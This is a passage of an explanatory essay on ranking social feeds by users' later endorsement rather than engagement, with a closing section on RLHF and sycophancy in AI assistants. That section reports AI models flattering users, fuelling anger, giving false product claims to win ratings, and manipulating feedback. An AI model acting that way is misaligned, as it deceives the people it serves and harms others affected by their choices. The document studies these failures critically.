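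Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the answers to rank videos. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. The prediction, p, is therefore the chance of a positive answer among viewers who don't answer neutrally. If 30% of viewers are neutral, a p of 0.80 means 56% of all viewers would say they were likely to return for similar posts.

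The ranking formula uses p only when it is high or low:

- If p is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p).
- In between, the score stays the same.

The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it drew positive answers. For the lower threshold they aimed for 60% negative answers, so about four in ten of the videos they demoted had drawn a positive one. If we substitute the endorsement figures of items A, B and C from the earlier example for p, and set α to 0.05 and β to 0.5, the items score 0.21, 0.20 and 0.15, and the order stays A, B, C. Raising α to 0.15 moves C to the top with 0.25.

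In a 14-day experiment, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%, while the rate of likes rose by 0.169%. The researchers label these figures both as percentages and as percentage points. The change mostly kept people from seeing videos they would have rejected immediately.

### Training the main model on the answers

Kuaishou builds survey answers into its main model instead of adding a separate term to the score. While a video plays, a small box shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which users can answer with "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The box appears only after they have watched for seven seconds or half of the video.

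If the company simply mixed these answers into its training data, the behavioural records would swamp them. Li and colleagues therefore gave the model a small set of extra parameters that only the questionnaire answers can change. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The first penalty trains the main model to predict behaviour. The second trains the extra part of the model to score satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. For each pair, it equals −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, s₁ is the satisfying video's score and s₂ is the dissatisfying video's score. The penalty is 0.31 if s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. The third penalty transfers the users' preferences to the main model, using a method AI developers use to train language models on human comparisons.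 The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the answers count.

In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Li and colleagues interpret the longer use as a sign of sustained value to users. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer use can come from either wanted or unwanted videos, and a week is too short to tell which caused the increase.

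Their check on the questionnaire also has a weakness. They took the answers to be valid because people engaged more than average with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called dissatisfying. But one would expect answers given mid-video to match engagement, and answers that reflected regret about time spent might well fail the same check.

### Value as a hidden variable

A company can also estimate what people value without a survey if it is confident it knows what one action means. In their Twitter model, Milli and colleagues use clicks on "See less often", assuming that nobody clicks it on something they value. Their data covered three days of interactions with notifications about tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user.

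Their method works much like weighting survey answers. In an invented example, users click on 10,000 notifications and do not value 3,500 of them. They choose "See less often" on 70. By assumption, all 70 are among the 3,500, so users reject 2% of the clicked notifications they do not value, and each rejection stands for 50 such notifications. If users reply to 1,000 of the tweets and reject 2 of those, the 2 rejections stand for 100 unvalued tweets, so a reply indicates value 90% of the time. If they watch 2,000 videos and reject 10, watching indicates value 75% of the time.

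The calculation requires three assumptions:

1. The trusted action is informative about value whatever else the user did.
2. It comes last, so it does not cause any of the other actions.
3. Once a user has taken it, knowing what led up to it (a click, for instance) reveals nothing more about whether she valued the item.

The researchers also have to specify how the actions depend on one another. At first they left out that people often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. Starting from 50%, that version estimated the probability of value at 32% after a click and 57% after a reply, so a click counted as evidence against value. When they added the link between clicking and rejecting, the estimates rose to 65% and 93%. The probability was 77% after watching a video and 95% after staying on a tweet for more than 12 seconds.

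The figure of 3,500 also has to be estimated. Milli and colleagues estimated its equivalent by comparing notifications sent at random with those the algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of those the algorithm chose. They warn that this approach is rough, because an algorithm tuned for clicks can attract more clicks without giving people anything they value more.

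The method also assumes that replying does not affect whether someone rejects a tweet she does not value. If people who reply in anger would rather continue the argument than click "See less often", few of their replies will coincide with a rejection, and the model will overestimate how much they value the tweets. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing such estimates with survey answers but did not do so themselves. They checked only whether the relations between actions looked reasonable.

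The method doesn't require the trusted action to happen during use, however. A company could instead use a next-day answer of "sorry I saw it", provided it accounts for asking only a few people. The hidden variable would then be much closer to endorsement.

### Value inferred from return visits

Agarwal and colleagues look at when people come back. Their model, which the previous section introduced, gives each user a rate of visits that jumps after every session and then decays:

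rate at time t = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The user's baseline rate of visits is μ. A session triggers α₁ further visits on average through impulse and α₂ through benefit, and the decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how soon these visits come. By assumption, β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

Suppose that a session of celebrity gossip has an α₁ of 0.40 and an α₂ of 0.05, and that a session of cookery lessons has the reverse. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 0.1 per day, they raise the rate of visits as follows:

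| Time since the session | Gossip: extra visits per day | Cookery: extra visits per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.36 | 0.21 |
| 3 days | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Total extra visits triggered directly | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A company that counted only return visits would rate the two sessions equally. The timing of those visits shows that gossip brings people back within hours, while cookery still has an effect days later.

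To apply this to individual items, the researchers describe each item by a list of numbers (a *vector*) and each user by two vectors, one for what she finds moreish and one for what benefits her. The closer a session's average item is to one of her vectors, the larger the corresponding α. The company finds the vectors that best explain when she visits, then ranks items by the benefit vector alone.

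This approach avoids nonresponse, and people who leave still provide evidence by not returning. But it fits each user separately, and someone who opens the app once a week provides only about fifty visits a year. It also averages everything in a session, so if the student who stayed up until half past eleven watched one useful cookery lesson and 99 pranks, the lesson would make up 1% of that evening's average.

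### Whether ranking by survey answers keeps users

In the summary of the 2024 workshop, Cunningham and colleagues are fairly confident that item surveys can increase retention, but they are more careful in the body of the paper. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys had not. The result depended on the wording, the period, and whether the platform counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

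They cite a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, in which adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Companies have since published some results on retention:

| System | Length of test | Reported effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| UTIS | Not stated | Improved, with no figure |
| Retentive Relevance | 14 days | Sessions per user up 0.030% (±0.026) |
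| Kuaishou | 7 days | "7-day lifetime" up 0.042% and 0.043% |

An increase of 0.030% is three more sessions in every 10,000, and the lower end of the margin of error is close to zero. Such an effect can matter to a company with billions of users. But all three reports come from the companies themselves, which have less reason to publish the surveys that failed.

None of the tests establishes a long-term effect. In the first version of their paper, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote of long-term satisfaction and sustained retention. In the 2026 version, they say that their results concern the next day and a two-week experiment, and do not establish longer-term effects on value to users.

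The results for UTIS and Retentive Relevance can also both be true. Meta says that ranking by predicted interest improved retention, but answers to the same interest question did not help Bakhshi and colleagues predict who would return. A person's opinion of one video may be a weak predictor of whether she will return tomorrow, while a small improvement to every video in her feed still makes her slightly more likely to return.

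### Whether any of them predicts endorsement

The student's late evening is a useful test, because she enjoyed the videos and was sorry about the evening. Each system would probably have learned something favourable from it:

| System | What it estimates | What it would learn from her evening |
|---|---|---|
| UTIS | Whether a video matches her interests | Most of the videos did |
| Retentive Relevance | Whether she expects to return for similar posts | She does, and she is right |
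| Kuaishou | Whether she is satisfied with the video that is playing | She is |
| Milli and colleagues | Whether she values an item, given what she did with it | She watched to the end and rejected nothing |
| Agarwal and colleagues | How much a session benefits her, given when she returns | If she returns every night from habit, the evening may look beneficial |

The first three systems predict immediate ratings, and the other two estimate value from behaviour. The question about returning is the furthest from endorsement, even though it concerns the future, because users answer it by predicting what they will do rather than saying what they want to do. The student could answer "very likely" at eleven at night while hoping she won't return.

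Bakhshi and colleagues say they chose their question because it should predict retention. The evidence is mixed on whether Meta chose the UTIS question for the same reason. Meta's stated aim was to find out what people care about, and the question predicted poorly who would return, which would be odd if Meta had picked it to predict retention. But Meta presents better retention as a reason for using the model at every stage. Whatever its motive for choosing a question, a company that keeps only the survey models that raise retention will end up with answers that agree with retention. It would drop a question that led people to use the app less, even if they were happier as a result.

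YouTube's predictions of next-day star ratings, mentioned earlier, appear to come closest to endorsement, but they concern single videos.

A model of endorsement for whole sessions has a further difficulty, because one answer covers many items. If the student regrets an evening of a hundred videos, the company could label all hundred "sorry" and average over many users to find the videos that recur in regretted sessions. But that would penalise harmless videos that people happen to watch at midnight. The model would need the time of day, the length of the session so far and each video's position in it to attribute some of the regret to the hour. It might then turn out that no particular video caused the regret, and that the hundredth was a mistake only because she had already watched 99. In that case, reordering the videos would not help her, though ending the session earlier might.

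## Should endorsement be a target, a limit or only a check?

The company whose app kept the student up until half past eleven could end her sessions sooner, reorder her videos, or only record that she regretted it. Its choice depends on the role it gives endorsement. It can measure endorsement without optimizing for it, reject changes that push endorsement below a minimum, weight it alongside engagement in the objective, or make it the whole objective.

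Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has tested four new versions of its feed using a next-day survey:

| Feed | Minutes watched per user per day | Evenings users are glad of |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 50% |
| P | 66 | 46% |
| Q | 62 | 50% |
| R | 57 | 58% |
| S | 35 | 70% |

If endorsement is only a check, the company chooses by viewing time, so it launches P and then learns that users are less glad of how they spent their evenings. If it requires at least 50% endorsement, it launches Q, which has the most viewing of the versions that pass. If it treats one percentage point of endorsement as worth one minute of viewing, it launches R, with a total of 115. It would launch P instead if it valued a point at less than 0.75 minutes, and S if it valued a point at more than about 1.83. If it cares only about endorsement, it also launches S.

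### Measuring endorsement without tuning anything to it

Survey answers are most trustworthy when nobody has tuned the feed to improve them. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a field experiment that met this condition, published in *Nature* in May 2026. William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and gave each one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third, called "diversified extremity", to show fewer posts from people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones.

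Participants answered a survey every week, and none of the feeds learned from their answers. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed also contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

No model had learned which posts raise enjoyment scores, so tuning probably doesn't explain the higher scores. The evidence is still limited, because people can enjoy a platform without being glad of the time they spend on it, Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short period.

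The main weakness of a check is that a company can ignore it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". So Facebook knew that engagement and later judgement differed. But knowing this doesn't oblige a company to act, and a company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to launch P anyway.

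A check has more force if people outside the company can see the results. *Better Feeds*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes that the law require platforms to run *holdout* experiments, in which some users keep an unchanged feed for at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the results, and an independent auditor would examine them. Platforms would also disclose how they measure "long-term user value" and which measures they use to judge the teams that build the ranking. A team whose bonus depends on viewing time will favour P whatever the survey finds. Moehring and colleagues want auditors to check these measures too, since a company could publish one set and judge its staff by another. They add that public authorities can survey users of several platforms without access to company data.

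The proposals define long-term user value as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This is broader than endorsement, because the subscriber's unwatched documentaries could count as an aspiration even if he would not be glad to spend his evenings on them. The disclosure rule also lets each platform choose its own measure, and Moehring and colleagues include daily use among the possibilities, so a company could publish its retention figures and call them long-term value. Elsewhere they say that predictions of long-term value need evidence of wishes users have actually expressed. The disclosure rule would be harder to evade if it included this condition.

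### A minimum that every change must meet

If a company sets a minimum for endorsement, it doesn't have to decide how many minutes of viewing to trade for an evening the user is glad about. It can also apply the minimum to whole evenings, whereas a ranking formula needs a prediction for every video. Engineers also have less reason to look for tricks that raise the survey score, because they spend most of their effort on raising engagement.

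But small losses can add up. If each of ten changes lowers the share of glad evenings by half a point, each loss may be too small for the survey to detect. The company approves all ten, and the share falls from 50% to 45%.

Repeated attempts also weaken a minimum. Suppose the company rejects any version whose measured endorsement falls by more than one point, and the standard error of that measurement is one point. A version that actually lowers endorsement by two points has a 16% chance of passing. If a team submits five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 58%.

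Both problems have practical remedies. The company can keep the minimum at its level on a particular date, so that it doesn't fall with each launch, and compare the current feed with a holdout group that still has the old one. That comparison would show the whole five-point loss. The company can also survey a new sample before launching any version that passes the first survey. The chance that at least one of the five harmful versions passes both surveys is about 12%.

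In 2020, Facebook required engagement to stay above a minimum, even when that meant acting less on users' survey answers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook trained a model to predict these answers and gave a lower ranking to posts with a predicted answer of "bad".

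In the first test, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then ranked down a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never decides on a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent, but the summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying something else. Roose and colleagues do not report how large the fall was, so readers cannot tell whether Facebook gave up a large improvement to avoid a tiny loss.

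### A weight in the objective, and Goodhart's law

A minimum can only reject versions that somebody has built. If the company's engineers build P and Q but never think of R, the minimum will not help them find it. A weight on predicted endorsement affects the position of every item in every feed, so the system can find improvements that no engineer thought of.

The usual objection is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. The simplest version involves only random error. Suppose that

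predicted endorsement = true endorsement + noise

where true endorsement and noise are independent, follow bell curves with an average of zero, and have the same variance. The unit is one standard deviation of true endorsement. If a video scores 3, part of that score is probably luck. Its expected true endorsement is

3 × variance of true endorsement / (variance of true endorsement + variance of noise) = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5

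A company that picks the video with the highest score will, on average, get less value than the score suggests. A video that scores 2, for example, has an expected value of 1. The company has still made the best choice available, because videos with higher scores also have higher expected values.

The order can be wrong if some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose a video about a rare subject scores 3, but the noise in its score has three times the usual variance because few people have answered questions about the subject. Its expected value is only 0.75, which is lower than the expected value of the ordinary video that scores 2. The company can correct this by moving uncertain predictions closer to the average.

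Errors that favour a particular kind of content do more damage. Suppose that one video in ten sounds worthy, and that people add 2 points to their survey answers for such videos because "glad" seems the respectable reply. Worthy-sounding videos are truly no better or worse on average than the others. The score is now

predicted endorsement = true endorsement + noise + 2 if the video sounds worthy

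| Video | Predicted endorsement | Expected true endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Worthy-sounding lecture | 3.0 | (3.0 − 2)/2 = 0.5 |
| Ordinary comedy | 2.5 | 2.5/2 = 1.25 |

The system ranks the lecture first, although people would actually be much gladder to have watched the comedy. Calibrating the model against survey answers makes this worse, because the answers contain the same error. A model calibrated separately for each kind of video would predict an answer of 2.5 for the lecture, twice the 1.25 it would predict for the comedy. Collecting a million more answers would reduce the noise but leave the 2-point error in place.

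The error also matters more when a company chooses videos more strictly. About 39 of 1,000 videos score above 3, and 24 of those sound worthy. About ten score above 4, and eight of those sound worthy. A company that shows people only its highest-scoring videos will mostly show them videos that sound worthy, which is the kind it overrates.

Video creators can add to the problem, though the survey may have been accurate before they knew that it affected their audience. Suppose a creator has ten hours to spend on a video. Each hour of research adds 0.2 to the video's true endorsement, and so to its score. Each hour spent on a solemn title, a bookshelf and piano music adds 0.5 to the score and nothing to true endorsement. Ten hours of research produce a score of 2 and true endorsement of 2, while ten hours of work on presentation produce a score of 5 and true endorsement of 0.

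Something similar has happened with engagement. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on internal Facebook documents about a ranking change that gave heavy weight to reshared material. According to the documents, some European political parties told the company that the algorithm had made them shift their policy positions to do better on the platform. Titles are easier to change than policies, so video makers will probably change theirs to gain reach.

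A weight can still be useful if the company limits how much it relies on any single measure. Engagement and endorsement have different faults, so each can partly correct the other. The solemn but empty video may get a high endorsement score, but people will probably stop watching it early, so a formula that counts both would rank it lower than one that counts endorsement alone.

The company should also keep one differently worded survey question out of training. If predicted endorsement rises by five points after a launch but answers to that question rise by only one, most of the apparent gain is probably an error. The two questions may share some faults, such as a bias towards respectable answers, so the company should also check whether people choose the videos the system favours when they plan an evening in advance.

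### Endorsement as the whole objective

If the company believes only users' later judgement matters, putting any weight on engagement leads it to show some videos that users will be less glad they watched. Making endorsement the whole objective avoids this and removes the need to argue over weights. A public broadcaster or a subscription service without advertising might be able to afford version S.

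Elon Musk came close to announcing such an objective for Twitter, now X. In May 2023 he wrote that the company was trying to "maximize unregretted user minutes" (MobileSyrup, 2023). The month before, he had said that this mattered more than the number of users or any other measure. When he asked on Twitter whether people's feeds were better than six months earlier, 45.9% of respondents said better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. The respondents were whoever saw the poll and chose to answer, so the results cannot be treated as a survey of Twitter's users.

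Musk's target of unregretted minutes is also flawed because regretted minutes don't count against it. A feed that gives someone 60 minutes she doesn't regret and 60 that she does would score higher than one that gives her 55 unregretted minutes and no regretted ones. Subtracting regretted minutes would fix that example, but it would not address the argument by Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook data scientist, that platforms should create positive experiences as well as avoid negative ones. An unregretted hour that someone barely remembers counts as much as one that changed her mind about something.

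In October 2026 Musk announced two new models for X. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, one predicts more accurately how long someone will view a post, and the other looks for posts that people read to the end. Musk also shared a chart of daily "user active seconds", which he said were reaching new highs almost every day. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that nobody has independently verified the figures and that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models will have.

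Reading a post to the end is better evidence of interest than pausing on it, but people also finish posts that make them angry. A user active second counts the same whether or not the user regrets it. Social Media Today's *X Adds New Features, Claims Record User Engagement* reports that in January 2026 X's head of product had also described success in terms of time, claiming that new users were spending 43% longer in the app. X may measure regret privately, but these public claims cover only the time users spent, while Musk's 2023 target also included whether they regretted it.

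### Raising the score by changing the user

If a system's only goal is to raise endorsement, the easiest way may be to change what people endorse. The subscriber whose service dropped its documentaries came to say he was perfectly happy with dating shows. If a system learns that people with a single strong taste are easier to please, it may steer him towards one even if nobody at the company intended it.

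In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with engagement as the system's goal. They simulated users and represented each user's tastes as an angle on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a system could get more engagement by shifting tastes toward those angles. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy.

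One system in the simulation used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole series of choices. It pushed users' tastes away from where they had started and towards a single spot. Another system, which looked only one choice ahead, did the same to a lesser degree, so a company can't avoid the problem just by limiting how far ahead its system looks.

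Carroll and colleagues propose a safeguard with four steps:

1. The company trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate their tastes and how those tastes change.
2. It simulates how users' tastes would develop under the new system.
3. It simulates how they would develop if the service showed items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the result "natural preference shifts".
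4. It judges the items users would choose under the new system by three sets of tastes: those users would have by then, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

They then train the system on the sum

value by later tastes + ν₁ × value by original tastes + ν₂ × value by natural tastes

where the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how strongly the company discourages changes in taste. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight. These are the average totals per simulated user:

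| Tastes used to judge the items | Next-choice system | Long-run system | Long-run system with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at the first row would choose the long-run system without the safeguard, although its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the safeguard's reduction in engagement slight. Engagement is about 30% lower than with the unrestricted long-run system and about 8% lower than with the next-choice system.

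The same calculation could use endorsement instead of engagement. Suppose the subscriber would be glad of 70% of his evenings with a mixed catalogue, judged by either his present or his later tastes. After a year of only dating shows, he would be glad of 85% of his evenings by his later tastes, but only 40% by his present ones. A system that counts only later endorsement would choose the dating shows, while one that adds the two percentages would choose the mixed catalogue, including its documentaries, by 140 to 125.

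The safeguard also discourages changes that people would welcome. A man who discovers birdwatching at fifty has moved far from his original tastes, and he may be right to be glad. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless systems and that random recommendations only approximate having no recommender. A company could partly allow for welcome changes by asking people in advance whether they want to see unfamiliar subjects, and relaxing the penalty for those who say yes.

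All of this evidence comes from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. A company would also have to estimate users' tastes from their behaviour. When the researchers trained the unrestricted system on a model estimated this way, the model put the system's value at 7.17, more than twice its true value of 3.36. The model still ranked the safer system higher, so a company could have used it to tell which system to avoid, but not how bad that system was.

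Field evidence suggests that some of a feed's effects on people can outlast it. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. A likely reason, described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), is that people using the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activist accounts and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed.

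A company therefore can't assume that switching off a system will undo a change the system caused in its users. But the experiment concerned political opinions, and the results do not show that X's algorithm changed opinions to raise engagement. Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change in either direction.

### Paternalism, harm to others and lost revenue

The student chose each video. If a company shows her fewer such videos because it predicts she will regret them tomorrow, it puts her later judgement ahead of her choice. The cases of Arpaly's Emily and the hospital receptionist give reason to doubt that this is always right. The prediction may also be based mostly on other people's answers, so the receptionist could lose her dating show because people with similar viewing habits wished they had watched something else.

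Ranking by engagement is also a value judgement, because it relies entirely on what users choose in the moment. Brady's diversified feed depended on judgements about content too, although he defends it in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* by saying that "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The feed was less likely to show toxic posts and more likely to show constructive ones, so somebody had to decide which were which. Every ranking involves such decisions, so it is more useful to ask whether users can see and reject them.

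Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms offer a choice of feeds, at least one of which aims at long-term value, and follow the preferences people set about what to show or block. For minors, the long-term feed would be the default, and a platform that knew too little about what minors value would have to give them a feed without personalisation. For countries outside the United States, they propose making long-term value the default for everyone. A default is a stronger intervention than an option because few people change their settings, but it still leaves the decision with the user if she can switch back in one step.

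Giving users more of what they say they want doesn't always protect other people. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by readers' stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and hostile, but readers saw relatively more tweets from their own political side. And if readers are glad to have seen a harmful post, such as the false accusation against a neighbour, giving endorsement more weight spreads that post further.

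The company needs a separate limit for harm to others. Facebook tried to measure such harm with its "bad for the world" question, but the answers depended on what viewers believed about a post. Viewers who believe an accusation in a post will say that spreading it is good for the world. Complaints from the people a post is about, along with fact-checking, would supply evidence that a survey of its audience cannot.

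A company also has to cover the income it gives up. Suppose a new feed reduces viewing and advertising income per user by 5%, but people like it enough that the share of users who leave each month falls from 5% to 4.5%. A group of users who joined at the same time will bring in less each month than a similar group on the old feed for ten months, and more from the eleventh. Their total income will catch up only after 26 months. A two-week test would show only the loss, while a 12-month holdout would be just long enough to show that monthly income had recovered.

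These figures assume a much larger effect on retention than the companies that rank by survey answers have reported. If retention doesn't improve, the company loses 5% of its advertising income. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which ranking for other values reduced engagement only slightly or moderately, but even a small percentage is a lot of money for a large platform. A company may also lose users to competitors that keep a moreish feed, which is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

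### Which role suits which situation

Endorsement should be only a check while the measure is new. Until a company has tested whether users' answers are stable and whether regret predicts the limits people set for themselves, it has no basis for rejecting changes because of those answers, let alone for training a system on them. Outside researchers and regulators will usually have to use endorsement only as a check because they don't control the ranking. Even a company that also uses endorsement as a target or a limit should keep one survey question that nobody uses to tune the system.

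A minimum level of endorsement suits a company that can measure endorsement for a whole feed but cannot predict it for single items. The company needs enough answers from users to detect a loss that matters. A minimum also works best when people regret the length of a session more than its contents, as the student did. The company can then test starting autoplay later or suggesting that people stop after 45 minutes, and reject versions that more people regret using.

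Giving endorsement a weight makes sense once predictions for single items agree with answers to an independent question, both before and after launch. The company needs recent answers about each main subject because creators will adapt. It should raise the weight in steps and stop if predicted endorsement rises but the independent answers do not improve. It should also keep the minimum in place, since a feed can keep someone up too late even if they welcome each video in it.

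Endorsement should be the whole objective only where mistakes do little harm and users have chosen the arrangement. An optional feed on a subscription service could meet those conditions if leaving it took one tap and the service regularly offered people things outside their usual tastes. The service would have to measure how many evenings people were glad to have spent on the feed, counting everyone who started using it, including those who left. A large platform that depends on advertising and carries posts about other people should not make endorsement its whole objective, because mistakes could do too much harm and the owners have too much reason to count users as glad whenever they come back.

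## Thumbs-up and later regret in AI assistants

A man quarrels with his brother about a loan, and late that night he asks an AI assistant which of them is right. The assistant agrees with him on every point and drafts a cutting message to his brother. The man taps the thumbs-up button and sends the message. By the next evening his brother has blocked his number, and the man regrets sending the message.

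The man's thumbs-up is an immediate rating, like the student's two "very good" answers. But the student had already watched the videos she was rating. People get most of a video's value while watching it, whereas the value of advice depends mostly on what happens after they act on it. The man's rating relied on a guess about how the message would turn out, and most of his reasons for that guess had just come from the assistant.

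Explicit ratings also affect assistants more directly than they affect feeds. Feed developers usually add them to the ranking as one more term, while assistant developers use them to train the model that writes the answers.

### Where the rating enters training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) both outline how developers train assistants. The process has roughly five steps:

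1. The developer trains a language model on a very large body of text.
2. It trains the model further on examples of good answers, which people or other models have written.
3. People rate answers or choose the better of two. Some are paid raters, and others are users who tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. The developer trains a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict these judgements.
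5. The assistant writes many answers, the preference model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

The last three steps are known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. Users have not yet acted on the advice at that point, and paid raters never will. If the advice later turns out badly, the rating used to train the preference model doesn't reflect that.

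Developers also reward answers for being correct, safe and in line with written principles. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes artificial data based on such principles, but that human feedback is still central.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why early ratings can teach a model to mislead. A user who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set is worth 1 to her with 8K and −1 without it. The shop's data omit the resolution of one cheap set, which has a 20% chance of being 8K.

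If the assistant tells her this, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it praises the set's "stunning 8K picture", she may become 90% sure and buy it. She then expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the true average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Ratings would reward the false praise if they were based on her expectations, and the honest answer if they were based on the outcome. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the added difficulty that the system can change the belief used as the measure.

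### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. It had made the model much more *sycophantic*, meaning that the model flattered users or agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It reported no separate tests of each change afterwards, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

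Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compared thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update.

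The A/B test could not independently check the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. If flattery raises those ratings, it raises both the reward in training and the test result. Asking users a week later how the advice had worked out might have produced a different result. User feedback still had some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend after the release, before it decided to withdraw the update.

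### Why people rate flattery highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering answers affect the people who receive them. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where writers describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

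In an experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the model to endorse what participants had done and another to disapprove. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to the disapproving one. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions.

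Two further experiments with 1,605 people used invented conflicts. Flattery had the same effects, even when participants believed the reply came from a human. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

This is strong evidence that a high rating can accompany worse judgement, at least by the standards of the people who judged the conflicts. Participants gave all their ratings in the same session, so the results are not evidence of later regret. The experiments also had no neutral version, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. A neutral version would be hard to write, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read replies meant to be neutral as approval.

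Waiting longer before asking might not reveal the problem either. If the assistant has convinced the man that his brother deserved the message, he may still be glad a month later that he sent it, because the answer he is judging has changed the standard he judges it by. His brother bears much of the harm, and a survey of the man's endorsement would miss that too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines a more serious danger, that a model singles out certain users to manipulate. Liang and colleagues cite it as recent evidence that language models can earn rewards in ways their developers did not intend.

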